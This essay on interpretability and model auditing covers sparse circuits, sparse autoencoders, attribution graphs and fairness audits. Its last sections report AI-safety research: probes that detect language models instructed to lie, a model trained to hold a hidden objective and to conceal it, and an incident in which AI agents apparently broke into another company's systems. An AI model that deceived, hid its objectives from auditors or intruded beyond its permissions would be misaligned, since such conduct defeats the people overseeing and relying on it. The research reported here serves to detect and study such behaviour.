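A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

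Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. The network could use three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Legal terms | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sport | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 rises for French and falls for the other two subjects, so no single name fits it. A later layer can still detect French by multiplying each neuron's activity by the number in the French row, adding the results, and treating a negative total as zero. French text on its own gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, which counts as zero. A legal text in French gives activities of 0.5 and 0.87, and both features come out at 0.5, half the value each would have alone. The arrangement therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

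Superposition also makes the weights hard to interpret. Two features that never occur together may still have a large weight between them, just because they share neurons.

### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe the idea of superposition as a dense network approximating a much larger sparse one. They tried to train the sparse network directly. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on Python code.

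After each ordinary training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at the start and gradually fewer over the first half of training, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It also allows only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

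The researchers then looked for the part of the model, or circuit, that performs a given task. They wrote 20 small tasks, such as predicting whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the search goes as follows:

1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which layers exchange information.
2. Freeze the activity of any node that is off at its average over the training data.
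3. Train the switches to reduce the error on the task, with a charge for every node that stays on.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The charge for each node works like the price of a leaf in a decision tree.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges (non-zero weights between nodes). In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. The model could still do the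 tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but mostly failed when they froze the circuit instead.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. From reading this circuit, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

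Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

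The researchers interpreted three small circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and still spent about a day on each. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so a reader who didn't already know the task would struggle to trace the circuit.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary, and they also say that circuit size doesn't fully capture intuitive notions of interpretability.

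### Small circuits that mislead

A pruned circuit is a post-hoc explanation of the model, so it can be wrong.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning program the nonsense task of following a sentence about a boy with "is" and a sentence about a girl with "when". The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes. By switching off selected parts of the model, the program had created a mechanism the model didn't use.

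A circuit can also perform a real task by a different method from the full model's. In sentences like "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. If the two names always have opposite genders, choosing the gender opposite to the second name works equally well. Drori pruned a model on sentences with opposite-gender names, then tested it on sentences with same-gender names. The full model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the pruned circuits used only the second name and got nearly all of these sentences wrong.

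Drori set the activity of unused nodes to zero instead of to its average. This made the circuits smaller, but Drori now suspects that it also made them less faithful, and they may be less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. One proposed fix is to let an adversary choose which unused nodes to switch off, so that a circuit can't depend on a convenient combination.

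Whether a network has become simpler can also depend on what is counted. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then retrained the rest. The circuits for recognising particular classes, such as alligators, had about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes. The average circuit in the original network used 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000, and the pruned networks' circuits used several hundred more. Zhang prefers to count nodes because those are what a reader has to interpret. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, imposed sparsity throughout training, when the network could still reorganise its computation to suit.

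### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network alone and rewrites its activity in terms of a larger set of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Let $x$ be the activity of one layer at one token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder calculates

$$z=\max(0,\;W_e x+b),\qquad \hat x = W_d z + c$$

where $z$ lists how active each feature is and $\hat x$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ from those features. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. A standard way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

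$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The left-hand term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity, and the other penalises active features. As in the lasso, the penalty on absolute size pushes most values to exactly zero. (The developer also has to fix the length of each direction, or training could shrink the penalty by making $z$ small and $W_d$ large.)

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives figures for an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, an early language model. The autoencoder replaces a layer's 768 numbers with a dictionary of 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. The dictionary is far larger than the layer, so the method doesn't make the network simpler. Researchers use it because its features are often easier to name than neurons.

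### Naming features and testing the names

A researcher or a language model names a feature by reading the passages where it is most active and describing what they have in common. In a method that OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023, another language model then uses only the name to predict how active the neuron will be at each token. The name's score measures how well these predictions match the neuron's real activity.

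A feature's name can fit the passages that suggested it but not others. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe a study of BERT, an early language model, in which the sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share a pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used a different set of sentences.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, guard against this with a stricter test, which they apply to single weights. They set a weight to zero and record where in a text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". If the rule is right, restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo most of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else should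 undo little. The score is

$$\min(\text{share undone where the rule applies},\; 1-\text{share undone elsewhere})$$

A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably on new text |
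|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore leaves fewer parts and makes individual parts more meaningful. In Gao's model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero inputs, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Nearly all the names for weights in dense models failed the strictest test, so testing on the original text would have badly inflated the result.

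Still, 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may be meaningful in ways the method can't express, because its rules refer only to nearby tokens and can't specify, for example, that a phrase refers to a person. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, so even a weight with a reliable rule may not be understandable.

### Attribution graphs

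A list of named features doesn't show how the network gets from one to another. Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace those steps. The graphs are based on cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder's features are used to predict the output of a layer's neurons rather than to reconstruct existing activity, and each feature can also contribute to later layers.

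To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers replace the neurons with the transcoder and hold each head's attention pattern fixed. This makes the remaining connections between features linear, so one feature's contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the contributions add up. The researchers then discard weak contributions and group similar features. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might lead from a Dallas feature to a Texas feature to the answer, Austin.

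Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method has worked on commercial models and on many kinds of behaviour. They object that it doesn't fully explain which positions attention heads attend to, and that the connections are too noisy to interpret without a separate graph for each prompt. A reader therefore sees something like one path through a decision tree rather than the whole tree.

The graph may also show the wrong path. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests transcoders on a toy model whose real mechanism is known, and finds that they can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. A graph with this fault could lead directly from Dallas to Austin, giving the right answer but hiding the intermediate step the reader wanted to see. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits, because attribution graphs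 aren't pruned directly for performance on a task, but thinks somebody should check.

### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid the naming step by starting from words. For each word in a model's vocabulary, their "Jacobian lens" finds the direction of activity that tends to make the model produce that word, immediately or later. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activity at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The lens uses the average effect of a small change there on the final layer, at the same token and later ones:

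$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts so that it reflects general tendencies more than the details of any one text. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lists before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The lists contained "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word was in the output.

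These directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activity. Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of each concept into two parts. The first was made of at most 16 word directions and accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the second was the remainder. They rescaled both parts to the same strength and repeated the sport experiment with various categories. Swapping the first part put the new answer among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

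The small part thus largely controls what the model can report, but the model also uses information outside it. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage set in the past, the model continued in the right tense although "past" didn't appear in the lists. The word appeared only when they asked about the tense directly. Similarly, a reader can see "nine" and "seven" without learning how the model squared three. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

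### A short description in unfamiliar terms

Researchers have completely described some small networks, but readers may not find the descriptions intuitive. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. If that number is 113, then 100 + 50 gives 37. A person would get this by adding the numbers and subtracting 113, whereas the network turns the numbers into angles.

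For a few frequencies $k$, let $\omega_k=2\pi k/113$. The network represents its inputs $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $\omega_k a$ and $\omega_k b$, and combines them with the identity

$$\cos\omega_k(a+b)=\cos\omega_k a\,\cos\omega_k b-\sin\omega_k a\,\sin\omega_k b$$

and a similar one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\sum_k \cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$$

Every cosine is 1 at the right answer, so the total is as high as possible. A single frequency would leave near ties. With $k=1$, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.61 with $k=40$, so the two frequencies together give it 0.39, compared with 2 for the right answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the trained networks used between three and eight frequencies.

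Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and activity and by removing particular frequencies. A table of all the sums would have 12,769 entries, so the formula is a very compact description. The formula didn't describe the network early in training, when the network was memorising examples. The network later built up the trigonometric mechanism and removed the memorised answers. The number of weights stayed the same throughout, so counting them couldn't have revealed the change.

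Few readers would call the formula intuitive. Picturing a clock hand that turns by $a$ and then by $b$ makes it easier to understand, and a mathematician might find it natural. But a feature such as the cosine of $\omega_{40}a$ has no everyday name, and few people would expect a machine to add this way. A reader who has learned the method also cannot assume that the next network uses it, since later researchers found that different training settings can produce different mechanisms.

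### Scoring dictionaries by description length

In sparse autoencoders, a larger dictionary tends to have narrower features, which may be easy to name, but there are more of them. Researchers call this feature splitting, and Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a dictionary with dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

They propose choosing between dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to send the network's activity to someone who already has the dictionary. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and the strength of each takes $B$ bits, the length per token is at most about

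$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

because the sender also has to say which features are active. The table compares three ways of describing GPT-2's activity, with $B=7$.

| Description | Active numbers | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| The raw activity | 768 | 5,376 |
| A separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplies $B$ by $\log_2 D$ instead of adding them, but the autoencoder's description is the shortest either way. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because it captures only 93% of the variance. It still shows why counting active features isn't enough, since choosing by that count alone would lead to the absurd dictionary with one feature per text.

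The same measure can determine when a feature should split. Suppose two concepts, A and B, each occur in 10% of texts. A dictionary can have one feature for each concept, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The following figures are invented.

| How often A and B occur together | Features | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of texts | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of texts | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
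| 9% of texts | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 9% of texts | A only, B only, both | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Splitting, which gives a combination of features its own feature, always lowers the number of active features, so a penalty on that number always encourages it, whereas minimising description length does so only when the combination is common enough to justify a separate feature.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. Among autoencoders that rebuilt the images equally well, very sparse ones had features resembling whole digits, and dense ones had features resembling small fragments. The shortest description used pen strokes, which can appear in many digits and seem to people like the most natural parts.

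This brings simplicity closer to intuitiveness, because Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a reader can understand each feature separately and then add the explanations up. In Räz's account, the same property makes linear models easy to grasp. But the number of bits depends on how often and how strongly features are active, not on what they mean, so two dictionaries with the same statistics get the same score even if people can name the features of only one. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that describing features in words takes a further step, and they didn't test with readers whether strokes are easier to understand.

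The dictionary also adds almost nothing to the measure, because the sender transmits it once and uses it for any amount of text. That makes sense for communication, but a person has to learn what all 25,000 features mean. As with decision trees, one case can take little work to follow even when the whole model is too large to take in.

### Whether large networks have a short description

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any method will produce an explanation of a large network that is both faithful and short. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind might have to fit into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times smaller. If such compression were possible, they argue, developers could have built a much smaller model in the first place. A summary might cover the main patterns, but it would lose the rare cases,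 which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has produced little in over a decade of work. A DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025 DeepMind deprioritized sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules.

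Modular addition shows that the number of weights in a network doesn't determine how short its description can be. It also supports their conditional claim, since anyone who knows the description can replace the network with a line of code. But the task already had a simple rule, and nobody knows of one for writing English or recognising pedestrians. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". When Leo Gao announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

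An explanation can be useful without covering the whole model or fitting into a paragraph. Nobody can hold a whole tax code in mind, but people can use one by looking up the part they need. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception. They also suggest using automated tools to interpret circuits too large for people to understand, though the tools' explanations would also need checking.

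The evidence on rare cases is mixed. The bracket circuit correctly predicted a failure on unusually long lists, the kind of case that Hendrycks and Hiscott expect an explanation to miss. But Drori's circuits gave the wrong answer for sentences only slightly different from those used to find them.

Researchers now disagree about how much understanding to aim for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish an ambitious approach, which seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from a pragmatic one, which judges methods by whether they help with specific safety tasks. They list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks, and leave open when anyone needs to understand the mechanism. The value of a partial account depends on the claim it has to support. A prediction that the model will fail on long lists can be tested with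 a long list, but a claim that nothing outside a circuit affects the result is much harder to check.

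## What an auditor can establish

How much of a model an auditor must understand depends on what the audit is meant to show. In an audit of the loan tree, the lender may want confirmation that the tree produced a certain refusal, or that the refusal depended on late payments. A regulator may want to know that no decision depends on ethnicity, and that the lender can fix a bad threshold without causing a new fault.

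| Claim | Does the model have to be simple? | Does it have to be intuitive? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model produced this decision, by these steps | Only if a person has to follow the steps | Only if the steps have to mean something | The exact model, code and inputs |
| The decision depends on late payments | No | Only the input in question | Permission to query the model |
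| No decision depends on ethnicity | In practice, yes, for a proof | Yes, every input | Data on how the inputs relate to ethnicity |
| The lender can fix a fault without creating another | It helps but isn't enough | The effect of each part must be graspable | Evidence about the right correction |

### Reproducing and tracing a decision

An auditor can reproduce a decision by running the model again on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. A computer can do this however large or unintuitive the model is. A match proves only that those inputs lead to that output. If a clerk mistyped a loan applicant's debt ratio and the model wrongly refused the loan as a result, the rerun will repeat the refusal.

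Tracing a decision means listing its steps in a form that a person can follow, so the path must be short. The inputs must also be meaningful for the trace to be useful. An auditor could trace a refusal to "V7 above 0.4" in a few seconds, but could not explain it to the applicant without knowing what V7 represents.

An auditor who can only query the lender's server must also consider that the lender might return an answer the model never gave. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. In the simulation, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar case that had the opposite prediction. A second network, called a probe, then had to distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones.

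When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it did no better than chance, however many queries it could make. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, also seeing the model's raw score improved the probe's performance by an average of 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05. A developer can easily swap one answer for another, but it is harder to fake several layers of activity that fit the query. The auditor didn't need to understand the layers to benefit from seeing them, because the probe learned which patterns went with dishonest answers.

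### Showing that a factor matters

One pair of cases can prove that a model depends on a factor. If the loan tree approves an applicant with one late payment but refuses her with three, and nothing else changes, then its decisions depend on late payments. The auditor can learn this without reading the tree, but has to know what the input means. If the input were labeled V7, with no description, the same test would show only that the tree depends on V7.

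Queries also work fairly well when nobody tells the auditor which factor to test. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from stroke patients and made 24 flawed copies. In some copies they reversed the effect of a known risk factor. In others they lowered the predicted risk for one group of patients, or added a sudden step at some age or blood pressure. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and saw only predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, missing it only in the three runs on the model with the smallest reversal.

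When Liu and Yang gave the auditor the weights of the two unflawed neural networks, its descriptions of the networks were hardly more accurate than before. In a companion study on simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the same language model had the weights in three runs and not in three others, and in all six it found a group of patients whose predictions were wrongly low.

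These tests were relatively easy, though. The prompt in the stroke study listed the three kinds of flaw, and the planted groups contained between 6% and 13% of patients. A fault that affects one patient in 10,000 would be much harder to find. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to search for the flaws found all 24, so the language model's main advantage was that nobody had to design its search.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these described real steps that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that the check could not find in the model. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on unflawed models. A report from such an auditor is therefore a suggestion that someone has to test with further queries.

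### Showing that a factor doesn't matter

It is much harder to show that *no* decision depends on a factor, since this is a claim about every possible applicant. Suppose an auditor tests a large network that takes ethnicity as an input, changes only the ethnicity of 3,000 applicants, and finds that no decision changes. At the usual 95% confidence level, the decision could still change for about one applicant in 1,000. A lender with 50,000 applicants a year could be treating about 50 of them differently because of their ethnicity.

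With the loan tree, the auditor reads three questions, sees that none of them mentions ethnicity, and has a proof. This is the claim for which simplicity does most. (For larger models the form matters too, since a program can settle the question quickly for a tree but not always for a linear model.)

But the proof covers less than a regulator probably wants. An innocuous input can act as a proxy, which means that it carries information about an attribute the model never sees. Take an invented lender whose small tree uses an applicant's postcode, and two ethnic groups that mostly live in different districts:

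| | Northern district | Southern district | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 applicants, 90% approved | 200 applicants, 50% approved | 82% approved |
| Group B | 200 applicants, 90% approved | 800 applicants, 50% approved | 58% approved |

Within each district, the two groups are approved at the same rate. Overall, Group B's approval rate is 24 percentage points lower, and guessing an applicant's group from her postcode would be correct 80% of the time. The tree's postcode question is short and meaningful, and a loan officer might well expect it, since some districts have weaker economies than others. But an auditor can't find the disparity by reading the tree, because the tree doesn't show where members of each group live.

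The auditor therefore has to measure outcomes by group. The difference between the groups' average predictions is called the demographic parity gap:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid \text{Group A}]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid \text{Group B}]\,\right|$$

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers with gaps of different sizes and tested how well a probe could estimate the gaps. For all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to hidden layers reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs. The estimate of the 24-point gap above has a standard error of about 9 points with 50 applicants from each group, and less than 1 point with 5,000 from each.

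A gap doesn't prove that postcode is only a proxy for ethnicity, because people in the southern district may repay less often. The auditor would need repayment records to find out. Deleting the postcode might not close the gap either, because other inputs can carry the same information. In the points table with 400 lines, 40 small and sensible deductions added up to a heavy penalty on tenants. A small model makes the search for proxies shorter, because three inputs can be combined in only seven ways and the auditor can check each combination against data on ethnicity.

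### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of finding a fault by reading a model comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Another program learned rules from one of the project's datasets, including a rule that a history of asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying.

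Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors decided that the rule was probably a true pattern. Patients with asthma usually went straight to hospital and often into intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

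The rule's prediction was accurate for patients who got the usual care. But the hospitals wanted to use the model to decide who got that care. A patient with asthma who was sent home because of the model's prediction would miss the treatment that had made her predicted risk low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to remove this pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They still decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

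Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It has 46 terms for single inputs, which a reader can look at as graphs, and 10 for pairs of inputs, which appear as heat maps. Each term adds something to a score $s$, and the predicted risk is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The additive model scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.84 on the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. The original networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these data, so the additive model ranked patients about as well as the networks did.

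The model's terms for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were all negative. The original project had not noticed the last two, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause as the first. The graph for heart rate was also odd, because it hardly distinguished between rates from 40 to 120. No patient in the data had a recorded rate in that range. The records give a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff entered zero for anyone who seemed normal.

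One can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it. Suppose the term is −0.3 and a patient with asthma has a total score of −2.5, and so a risk of 7.6%. Without the term, her score is −2.2 and her risk is 10%. If a doctor redraws the term as +0.3, her risk becomes 13%. Caruana and colleagues shift every term's graph to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the model's average score over those patients.

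An auditor can't tell from the data whether +0.3 is right, because they contain few asthma patients who went untreated. Somebody has to supply the number from medical knowledge. Testing the repaired model on past patients won't help, and would probably make the repair look like a mistake, because those patients received the same intensive care. This is a problem for anyone who wants to base trust only on a model's record.

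### Why the asthma term counts in the model's favour

The asthma term is intuitive in two of the three senses. It is meaningful, because every doctor knows what asthma is, and graspable, because the reader can see exactly how it changes the score, but it is not expected. If a definition of transparency required the parts of a model to agree with what readers already believe, the asthma term would make the additive model less transparent, even though it is the best example of how the model's transparency was useful. The same definition would not penalize a network that hid the pattern.

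A developer trying to do well on such a definition could require during training that asthma never lower the predicted risk. This would remove the dangerous prediction for asthma, but also the clue that led Caruana and colleagues to suspect other terms, which could still be wrong if the developer hadn't thought to constrain them too.

The doctors questioned the rule only because they expected the opposite, and a reader with no medical knowledge might not have questioned it. An auditor therefore needs expectations to compare with the model, and the model's parts must be clear enough for the comparison. The definition of transparency shouldn't require the model to match those expectations.

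A model's size also limits what an auditor can establish. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. An auditor who spent 30 seconds on each term would need about 37 hours, so Caruana and colleagues instead show the six terms that matter most for each of three patients. They consider the model fairly transparent, and it may be for a doctor considering one patient. But a short list like this could easily omit a term like the asthma one, particularly if that term affects few patients.

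### Correcting a fault without creating another

Editing one graph of an additive model leaves the others unchanged, but retraining the model without an input changes the graphs for related inputs, as Caruana and colleagues warn. Leaving out age changed the weight on flu vaccination in the same way. If a developer deleted asthma from the data and retrained the model, wheezing might become a proxy for asthma and lower the predicted risk, because wheezing patients often have asthma.

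Even a direct edit to a neural network tends to change predictions it wasn't meant to change. In Liu and Yang's simulated study, many deaths among women farmers over 65 went unrecorded, and a network with just 209 weights gave this group wrongly low predictions. The repair had to raise the group's scores by 1.6 without affecting anyone else's. Using a calculator, GPT-6 Astra raised them by about 1.5, but it also moved other patients' scores by an average of 0.2, enough to turn a risk of 10% into 8% or 12%. A script did slightly better but still moved the other patients' scores by 0.13.

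So a small network was harder to repair than an additive model with 56 terms, even though the additive model's graphs and heat maps almost certainly contain far more than 209 numbers. For this claim, the number of parts in a model matters less than whether a person can isolate each part's effect.

A simple way round the difficulty would be to leave the network alone and add 1.6 to its output whenever the patient is a woman farmer over 65. (Liu and Yang used a similar method to plant their flaws in the stroke models.) This would work on any model, however opaque, and would change nobody else's score. But the developer would have to know exactly which patients are affected. The method also does nothing about faults that nobody has found, and concern about such faults was the reason for rejecting the pneumonia networks.

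### Interpretable models that their owners withhold

An auditor may be unable to read a model that would be perfectly easy to read. Zhong and colleagues, whose lender disguises the rule "income under $5,000" by adding a condition about age, turn this disguise into a general method. An explanation counts as faithful if it contains every condition of some rule that the applicant meets:

$$\text{rule} \subseteq \text{explanation}$$

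The lender may add further conditions to a rejected applicant's explanation, up to a length limit, as long as they are true of her. The method picks the conditions that make the explanation cover the fewest past applicants, so that a competitor learns little from it. A later applicant who fits an explanation the lender has already given gets the same one. Approved applicants get no explanation.

The explanation traces how an applicant was refused, but she can't tell from it which of the conditions mattered. A 19-year-old might decide to try again in two years, although her age had nothing to do with the refusal.

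Because an explanation must include every condition of the rule it cites, a lender could not cite a rule that used a forbidden factor such as ethnicity without disclosing it. But when an applicant meets more than one rule, the lender can choose which to cite. An outside auditor also has to trust that the explanations are faithful. One approved applicant who meets the conditions given for a denial would prove that explanation false, but failing to find one proves little. The explanations don't show how approval rates differ between groups, so an auditor can't use them to rule out a proxy for a forbidden factor, and nobody can correct a threshold without knowing its value.

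An auditor could try to reconstruct the rules by sending many queries, but the competitor would use the same method, so a defence that slows down the competitor will also slow down the auditor. One remedy is to show the full model to an auditor who has promised to keep it secret. If the rules fit on a page, this is little burden on the lender, and the auditor can settle in an afternoon questions that thousands of queries might leave open. The case for access to a model's internals is strongest when the model is this simple, because the auditor can understand them.

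### What access adds when the model is too large to read

Companies resist giving access to large models for similar reasons. Goyal and colleagues mention trade secrets and the personal data a model may reveal. They also describe how limited access can be even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

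To measure the benefit of more access, Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four language models, which were instructed either to tell the truth about simple statements or to deceive. On the same scale as before, a probe given 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' hidden layers scored 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer it scored 0.98. Access to further layers added almost nothing.

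The probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor who didn't know what a probe was responding to would have had no warning of the drop. Internals can be useful to someone who doesn't understand them, but that person will find it hard to predict when they will stop being useful.

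### Searching for planted objectives

The most demanding tests of access are auditing games, in which one group trains a language model to have a secret objective and other groups try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a set of false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that there were 52 of these beliefs. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs.

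*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team limited to an API, which lets users send text and read replies, did not. This comparison can't show how much the weights helped, because the team with the weights also had the training data, and documents about chocolate and reward models would be a strong hint on their own.

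Researchers later replaced the human teams with language models, which can repeat a search many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent that held hundreds of conversations with each model found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

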